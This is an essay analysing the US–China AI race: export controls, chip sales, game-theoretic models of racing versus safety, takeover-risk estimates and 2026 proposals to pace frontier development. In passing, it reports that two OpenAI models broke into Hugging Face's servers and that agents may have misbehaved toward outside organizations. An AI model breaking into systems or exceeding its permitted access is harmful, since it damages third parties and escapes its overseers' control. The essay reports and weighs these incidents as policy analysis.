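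China's wider drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years earlier. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* dates the national network that pools computing power across the country to 2022, and describes how Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came to oversee both science policy and the chip program. The controls probably made this effort more urgent, but it's hard to say by how much. They also made it more difficult, because they cover the machines China needs to make its own chips.

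Despite China's push for self-sufficiency, Huawei still makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia after four years of broad export controls, and some of that depends on foreign parts. China will probably need American chips for most of the decade.

America has responded to China's restrictions in a similar way. In July 2025, three months after China imposed the license requirement for rare earths, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* argues that full self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic, but that reserves, second suppliers and some new factories could greatly reduce China's leverage. Japan made slow progress in reducing its own dependence after China cut Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010. China's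 share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent within a decade, which left Japan less dependent on China but still reliant on it for most of its imports.

America's advantage is likely to last longer than China's. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and mainly need money, permits and several years, while nobody outside the Netherlands has built a commercial extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. But if Beijing expects its leverage to shrink, it could be more willing to restrict mineral exports in the next few years than later.

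Both claims about mutual dependence are therefore partly right. Mutual dependence can push the two governments toward a deal while replacements are still years away, but each time either government uses it as a weapon, those replacements come sooner.

### Should America sell chips to China?

In December 2025, Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. A January 2026 rule allows licenses case by case and could cover up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). A million H200s would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. If we compare only Nvidia's and Huawei's new chips, and count every Nvidia chip not sold to China as belonging to America or its allies, those sales would cut the American advantage in computing power from about 26 to one to about 12 to one.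 Sales of three million H200s, McGuire's scenario, would cut it to about five to one.

Supporters of selling chips to China say that sales preserve American influence, because Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia keep writing software for its chips and Huawei earns less. Epoch AI describes how Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips could instead turn to Huawei's and find the faults in its software. Huawei would fix them, and the better software would attract more labs. This is the best argument for selling chips, because Huawei could catch up in software without better factories. In 2026 this process had barely begun, and Chinese labs still preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them.

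The argument about money is weaker. A memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, and China can't get enough AI chips from any source, so Huawei could still sell everything it made and Nvidia's chips would mostly add to the supply. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Astral Codex Ten adds that Beijing has wanted to make its own advanced technology for decades and can keep funding Chinese chipmakers while their customers buy American chips.

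Another argument is that a chip shortage forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can, and that Chinese models don't use compute more efficiently than American ones. It also notes that nobody who makes this argument proposes taking chips away from American labs to strengthen them. A subtler version is that a very large American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its top priority. That might be true, but it would also be a reason to accept safety rules that slow America down a little.

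McGuire thought that China had refused the H20 to get permission for a better chip. Yet after Washington approved the H200, Beijing kept Chinese companies waiting a long time for import licenses, which Tom's Hardware suggests was partly to give domestic chipmakers room to grow. If Beijing lets in only the chips that Chinese companies can't replace, sales will help its labs without making them more dependent on America or giving America more influence.

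The strongest objection to sales is that they can't be undone. Once an H200 is in China, it will work for years whatever Washington decides. But if a Chinese customer rents a chip in Malaysia, the owner can cut off access the same day. So a government that wanted influence over Chinese AI would prefer rentals to sales and license rentals that it could monitor and revoke. In 2026 the Trump administration did nearly the reverse, opening a path to sales in January and restricting rentals in November. It had some reason to, since the rented chips included models newer than the H200 and officials often couldn't tell who was using them. But it gave up a form of control that it could have tightened if China raced ahead, or relaxed in return for Chinese limits on AI.

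## What racing does to safety

Keeping the American lead would not be worthwhile if faster development made a catastrophe much more likely. Researchers cannot observe the same race run at two speeds, so they have built mathematical models in which developers choose how fast to go or how careful to be. There is much less evidence about how real labs behave under competitive pressure.

### Why a close race is dangerous

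*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

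A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to cut corners once these are equal, which happens when

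*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore afford precautions only in proportion to its lead. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.4 reduces that to 20 percent, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. (A lead of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.)

This supports Amodei's view that a lead can improve safety. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies an enmity close to 1, where the danger in the model is greatest.

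Knowing more about the competition can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67 percent if everybody knows everything, because teams that know the race is close cut their precautions to win it. With five teams, it rises from 80 to 83 percent.

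The results are so grim partly because the teams choose only once. They can't watch each other, respond, or agree to stop.

### When competitors hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it may become more likely as the gap grows. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

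Two firms that advance only as fast as safety research run no risk, but their profits grow more slowly than if they raced. Suppose racing at top speed raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and safety research advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research then raises profits by 5 percent a year, so racing together is more profitable only if the risk of disaster is below about 5 percent a year.

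Each firm's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better by holding back even if its rival raced. In between, both racing and holding back are stable. If the real risk is in that middle range, an American prediction that China will race anyway could be self-fulfilling.

Fudenberg and Koh study firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Under pacing, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond safety research and then waits, while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the results do apply to countries, an American government that followed this strategy would have to let China close the gap, which almost no American politician has offered to do.

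The two models also lead to different conclusions about information. Armstrong and his coauthors found that knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use the information only to decide how many corners to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can use it to catch a cheater and respond. America and China are closer to the second situation, since they will make many decisions over several years. That would change if AI progress became so fast that a single training run decided the race.

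*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every player no matter who causes it, so each player faces the same risk whether it deploys its AI now or waits. Even an enormous risk therefore doesn't slow anyone down. This result depends on waiting not reducing the danger. A country that is certain its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month gains no safety by waiting, but it does gain if its rival would wait too, or if the extra time would make either side's system safer.

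### More labs and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, they all shift resources toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value of building AGI is negative.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this seemingly irrational behavior can happen. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −10, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent whoever builds the AI. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 from building it, so it would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm can expect −2 if it stays out and −1.6 if it joins with an even chance of winning. So both firms join, even though both would have preferred that neither did. Dziuda gives the same explanation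 in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The same reasoning may also explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building it.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful about what one firm can do. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and spend more on safety, the rivals should slow down too. They also found that when there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. By the same logic, export controls that deprive a lab of chips could lead it to cut its safety work.

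*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much a common speed limit would help. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The labs share the risk of catastrophe, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

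| Who sets the speed | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three labs slows down alone | 0.06%; the others, 35% | | 57% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

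The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if racing were this dangerous, not whether it is. When Gan assumed a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule reduced it to about 4 percent.

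A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is what a month's delay costs because profits come later, *κ* is the strength of the competition, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan's values give 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a shared rule delays every lab equally, no lab loses the prize by waiting, and the requirement falls to *r*, or 0.25 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prize. A month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, while a year's head start makes them 2.5 times as good.

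The model also gives a reason to doubt that safety spending alone would solve the problem. If every lab raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs would also race faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and does not address the speed of development, so Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

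None of the three labs in this model is Chinese. Each races to beat the other two, so they would race just as hard if China had no AI industry. Competition with China matters mainly because politicians cite it as a reason not to impose a common rule.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the risk of disaster is high enough, the race is a stag hunt instead. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if not.

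The post's model has two sides with equal chances of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, a disaster −9, and a pause by both sides 0. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

| Risk of disaster | Both pause | It races and the other pauses | Both race | It pauses and the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

If the other side races, racing is the better reply whether the risk of disaster is 5 percent or 20 percent. If the other side pauses, racing is better at 5 percent but not at 20 percent. The threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster. In this example it is 10 percent. It would be 1 percent for someone who thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, and 50 percent for someone who thinks the loss and the gain are equally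 large.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, expected any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be "extremely unstable" because a country could easily break out of it. The stag hunt doesn't remove this worry, because each side still has to trust the other. With these payoffs and a 20 percent risk, a country does better by pausing if it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will pause too. At a 12 percent risk, it has to be more than 81 percent sure. Good verification therefore matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

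Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Washington put the risk at 20 percent and Beijing put it at 5 percent, Beijing would want to race even if it were certain that Washington would pause. President Trump has called warnings of this kind a hoax, so given his own estimate of the risk, he is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Should level rivals race less?

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. It may make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts at the beginning, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

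In the stag hunt, if America and China are equally likely to win and there is no risk of disaster, each has an expected payoff of 0 from racing, the same as from pausing. A country that fears losing more than it wants to win should then prefer to pause. If America has a 90 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing is 0.8, and it prefers racing to a joint pause as long as the risk of disaster is below about 8 percent.

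The main objection is that AI might have what Goldstein and Salib call momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before, as could happen with recursive self-improvement. They concede that a country already winning such a race has reason to race harder. But they argue that when two rivals are level, the first steps are worth little, and the other side can cancel them by spending more too.

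The argument is strongest when the two countries are level, but American models were four to eight months ahead in 2026. With that lead, America might still give up the race if it took the risk of disaster seriously, but it has more reason to keep racing than it would at parity. China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place.

Armstrong and his coauthors found that a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level, which makes an agreement at that point especially valuable. Without an agreement, a larger lead for either side is safer in their model. Goldstein and Salib's case depends on cooperation being possible, so Americans who think it isn't can accept their reasoning and still want to pull ahead.

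### One decision, with numbers

A simple calculation puts these considerations together. Let an American lead be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a Chinese lead *v*. Someone with a *v* of 0.4 would be indifferent between a certain Chinese lead and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of an American lead and a 60 percent chance of disaster. The value of a policy is

(1 − risk of disaster) × (chance that America leads + *v* × chance that China leads)

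To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that racing brings a 20 percent risk of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 90 percent chance that America leads. Pacing lowers the risk to 10 percent but also lowers the chance of leading to 70 percent.

| | *v* = 0.4 | *v* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.752 | 0.768 |
| Pacing | 0.738 | 0.792 |
| Pacing, if China slows down too | 0.819 | 0.846 |
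| Racing, with a 2% risk | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| Pacing, with a 1% risk | 0.812 | 0.871 |
| Pacing, with a 1% risk, if China slows down too | 0.901 | 0.931 |

Racing is slightly better when *v* is 0.4, and pacing is slightly better when *v* is 0.6. The switch comes at about 0.47. So two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about the policy because one is more afraid of the Chinese Communist Party.

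The facts matter more if the two countries' progress is linked. If China slows down because it has less to learn from America, the chance of keeping the lead while pacing might be 85 percent instead of 70. Pacing is then better at both values of *v*, and would still be better, by 0.765 to 0.72, if a Chinese lead were as bad as a disaster. At a *v* of 0.4, raising the chance of keeping the lead while pacing from 70 to 73 percent is enough to make pacing better, and nobody can estimate that chance to within three points.

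People who think AI is much safer should favor racing. If racing carries a 2 percent risk and pacing 1 percent, racing is better in every case shown, even with linked progress, because halving a small risk doesn't make up for a large loss in the chance of leading. So someone who wants America to pace has to argue that the risk is substantial, and someone who wants it to race has to argue that the risk is small or that pacing would reduce it very little.

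An American slowdown makes American labs safer, but a Chinese lab could still cause a disaster that harms everyone. If pacing reduced the total risk only from 20 to 15 percent, racing would be the better choice at both values of *v* unless China slowed down too.

### What labs do in practice

The evidence that competition makes American labs less careful is thin. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons. These stories make the worry credible, but they can't show how long the tests would have taken without competition, or whether the pressure came mainly from Chinese or American competitors.

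Competition can also improve safety. According to the same article, it should make companies invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, and this work is often hard to separate from making a better product. A company whose coding assistant deletes files will lose customers. But customers have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might escape its makers' control, and the article finds that companies neglect it.

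American labs have become more open in some respects, even as the race has intensified. According to the AI Futures Project, many companies have begun sharing information about risks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic has given METR access similar to an employee's. The group notes that METR's report contains no numerical estimates of risk. It also doubts that companies will volunteer much more, because doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

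Hegseth's memo to the Department of War is the clearest written example of speed taking priority over safety. It concerns how the armed forces adopt AI, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside AI labs.

Most Chinese labs publish little about safety. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model and Zhipu's newer GLM-5.2 both had weaker safeguards than American models, but it tested the two too differently to show whether Chinese safeguards have improved. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants buyers to prefer American models, though anyone can download these Chinese models and repeat the tests.

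Racing may not be the reason for this difference. Chinese labs have less money and fewer chips, and safeguards are less useful on a model whose users can remove them. Tests of safeguards also measure whether a model helps criminals, and provide little evidence of whether its makers can control it. OpenAI tests its models far more thoroughly than most Chinese labs do, but two of its models still broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

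China's safety practices do affect how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose someone values a safe Chinese lead at 0.6 but expects half of Chinese leads to end in disaster through carelessness. That person should use a *v* of 0.3, and racing then beats pacing by 0.744 to 0.711. If China slowed down too, pacing would still win, by 0.806 to 0.744. Poor Chinese safety standards are therefore a reason both to keep China behind and to help its labs improve.

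### Is a lead spent on safety?

Amodei wants a lead so that American labs can use part of it to make their systems safe. Several researchers have estimated how much that would help.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five situations that differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do. In the best, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and he put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent. In the second, the US government secures one to three years. In the third, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, only a small team inside a company works on the problem, with limited compute. In the fifth and worst, hardly anybody tries, and he put the risk at 75 percent.

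| Estimate | Time gained for safety work | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, almost no effort | hardly any | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | none | 75% |
| Gan, common rule with limited delay | 12 months | 47% |
| AI Futures Project, risk limits while staying ahead of China | at most about a year | about 40% |
| Gan, common rule with no limit | 51 months | 6% |
| Greenblatt, strong international cooperation | about 10 years | 7% |

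These estimates are less consistent than they look. Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project, and the other figures are personal judgments by people who consider AI very dangerous. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they don't assume a race at full speed. Greenblatt's scenarios with more time also involve more effort, so time doesn't explain the whole difference between 75 and 7 percent, and a company could have a nine-month lead without using any of it for safety.

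If the estimates for a year are roughly right, each month of lead used for safety work reduces risk by an average of two to three percentage points. Even the present American lead would then be worth using this way. But some months matter much more than others. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, when AI is most capable and improving fastest. The AI Futures Project also considers late the most important time to slow down, partly because AI could by then do much of the safety research itself.

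If AI progress has momentum, each month of lead becomes more valuable as AI improves, so a government that has reserved its lead for safety work will have the strongest reason to keep it just when it should slow down and use it. This makes Goldstein and Salib's account of momentum hard to combine with Amodei's plan for using a lead.

American labs would also have to slow down together to use the US lead for safety, since each has American competitors close behind. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces risk only 27 percent as much as applying the same limit to all three labs.

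Companies have held back some models because of safety concerns. That cost them sales, but it is weak evidence that they would also slow their research.

The AI Futures Project wants auditors to be able to check how a lead is used. One of its proposals would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for building more capable models. Companies would have to publish nearly everything produced with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got for free, and regulators wouldn't have to decide which experiments count as safety work.

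The group doesn't expect anything like this to happen by default. According to the website Timewell, its scenario *AI 2040* rates a race at full speed as the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent, and gives the group's preferred agreement between the United States and China a probability of 3 to 15 percent.

Even in the example of a well-spent lead, the risk is alarming by the standards of other industries. A total risk of 40 percent works out to roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. American aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

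## What slowing down would cost, alone or with China

"Slowing down" can mean anything from publishing test results to a treaty that puts data centers under inspection. It could shorten the American lead by a few days or eliminate it, so it makes sense to start with the smallest step.

### Ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated how much California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal on AI safety would set back the United States in its competition with China. These measures require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow. The companies must also test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report any that could to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

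Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company and expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People who work at AI labs told him the true figure was about 1 percent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and location checks on chips, which safety advocates will probably ask for next. If America could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best, the combined 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

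Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, America would lose three to six days if the rules add 2 percent, as he estimates. If they add 20 percent, ten times his estimate, the advantage would fall to 8.3 times and America would lose one to two months.

The 1 percent figure comes from informal conversations, and it expresses delay as money, which can be misleading. A required month of testing before each release might cost a company very little, but it would take a month off the American lead in released models. The company could continue its research during that month, so its internal lead wouldn't have to shrink. The laws Alexander describes don't include a wait like this. Safety testing also uses the time of skilled researchers, whom companies can't easily replace by spending more.

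The estimate also leaves out laws that affect small firms. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A large company can afford this, but a small one might decide not to use AI. Alexander considers such laws more dangerous to America's position than safety laws, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against Colorado's law than against the safety laws people usually use it to oppose.

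Some safety rules might even help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location checks would make chips harder to smuggle. Rules could also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. If there were a 10 percent chance that an accident would shut down American AI development for six months, halving that chance would save nine days on average, while a 1 percent increase in training costs delays development by two or three days.

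In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri doubts that removing rules helps a country at all, because rivals catch up within months while the dangers remain. This goes further than Alexander, who accepts that there is a race and argues that safety rules hardly affect it. Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. That depends on the rules, since fifty different state laws could easily slow them down.

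People who want America to go fast have little reason to oppose laws like SB 53. Opponents of racing support them anyway, and people who think the two countries' progress is linked should care most about the security requirements, which would leave China less to copy. All three groups would have to reconsider if the rules delayed American models by several months. Companies could help show whether they do by publishing how long their safety tests take.

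### The letter and Amodei's first essay

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter Pacing the Frontier. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signers asked the US government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The United States would lose almost none of its lead by building these tools, since it could decide later whether to use them.

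In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for an actual slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

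He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a slowdown, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. Amodei thought this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He now believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

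As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In 2026 that lead was four to eight months, so America could slow down for a full year only if export controls lengthened the lead, if Chinese labs also slowed down because they had less to copy, or if China agreed to slow down.

Amodei supports the limit because he thinks China could use a lead in AI to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard objects that drones also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers, so a better model wouldn't be enough. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. But Amodei does say that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and his argument only requires that they might keep control.

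### The November essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader powers to pace frontier AI development. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even if the company only uses it internally.

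The speed limit is the most specific part. When a company finishes a much better model today, it can immediately use that model to help build the next one. Amodei would make it wait 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend the wait. The company could still sell the model and continue its research with older ones. The AI Futures Project had suggested a similar wait of nine months.

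Dario Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also supported three bills on chips. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. This would make it harder for AI companies to use a weak federal law to shield themselves from stronger ones.

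Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models. It also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects:

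| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he thinks the model somewhat understates this effect. All these estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the legal wait are based on one that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a law that covered only major new models would delay AI less.

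Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate us from extremely dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days. The wait is more useful as a trial, because if Anthropic can show that it kept its newest model out of its research for two weeks, Congress will have a better idea of how to enforce a longer one.

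### How other companies responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei's first essay within hours. He promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also admitted that emphasizing safety more would have a cost but thought it would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, responded favorably too.

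Companies that support slowing AI development would first have to agree on what to limit, as Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). They could limit a model's abilities, the compute they use for research, or the share of their resources that goes into new models. They would then need a way to check compliance and a government willing to bind companies that refused. In mid-September, Leicht had seen little serious discussion of Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry, and not every frontier company supported pacing.

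### Would pacing lose the lead?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would benefit. An UnHerd article by Leavy (2026) is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and officials say much the same about any pause.

Anthropic's 14-day wait alone would give up little of the US lead, but the wait that Amodei wants in law would give up much more. If China didn't slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead and could eliminate a four-month one. Amodei's law therefore comes close to the limit he set himself, and a wait much longer than 90 days would probably exceed it unless Chinese labs slowed down too.

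Parrack gives two reasons to think America can tolerate this. One is that going too fast also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents may have misbehaved toward them. If more careful development prevented such setbacks, it might take no longer overall. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company, and some of those setbacks might have happened at a slower pace too.

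The other reason is that America has about nine times as much compute as China. If China used half of its compute for AI research, America could match that with about 6 percent of its own. That would leave America with 17 times as much compute as China for everything else, including running AI for businesses and the military. So even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, America could run far more copies of its own.

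Parrack's argument is strong as long as export controls work. But America's compute is split among several competing companies, while China's government could combine the resources of its labs. A large supply of chips also wouldn't help much if a slightly better Chinese model could disable American data centers. The argument therefore applies better to a long economic competition than to a short race to a decisive weapon.

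### Self-interest and antitrust law

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf describes Amodei's proposals as rules that all benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he wanted the government to require practices that Anthropic had already adopted. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

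Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can do their job. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but the government requires those officials to be there, and banks that ignore them face large fines. Evaluators who earn much less than the people they examine may hope to be hired by the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

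Amodei partly answers this in his November proposal, where he wants the law to require evaluators at every company. The self-interest objection is also weaker against the waiting period, which would reduce the leading company's advantage. Still, Anthropic has sacrificed little so far. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so investors don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much.

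Antitrust law creates a different problem, because competitors who agree to offer customers less may be breaking the law even if their reasons are good. Within about a week of the September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements by Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

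*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use those meetings to keep prices up or new competitors out. A law that sets the same limit for everyone would avoid most of this problem. Companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves, and the government, not the leading labs, would decide how long they must wait.

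### What each view recommends for American companies

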